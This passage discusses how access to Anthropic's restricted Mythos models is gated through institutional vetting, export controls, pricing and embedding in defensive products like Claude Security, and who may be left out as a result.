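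A strict check can exclude people who have good reasons but no institution to vouch for them. One route to Mythos, Project Glasswing, focuses on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements, according to SecurityWeek. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need the same help but have no security department to meet those requirements. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* predicts that approval requirements and usage costs will widen the gap between rich and poor security teams. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 now cost the same per token, so price no longer adds to the disadvantage of being refused approval, but heavy use of either is still expensive.

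Governments also influence who qualifies. Export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a group of US organisations after the US government approved. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still limited to organisations in the United States. A foreign hospital could have been refused because of its location, even if it had the same reason to ask as an American one.

Anthropic has also put Mythos inside defensive products, which avoids some of these disputes. Claude Security, for example, uses Mythos 5.2 to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs for a person to review. The customer gets the repair without being able to ask the model for an exploit. This approach works for tasks that a company can define in advance, but it is less useful to a scientist whose next question depends on the answer to the last one.
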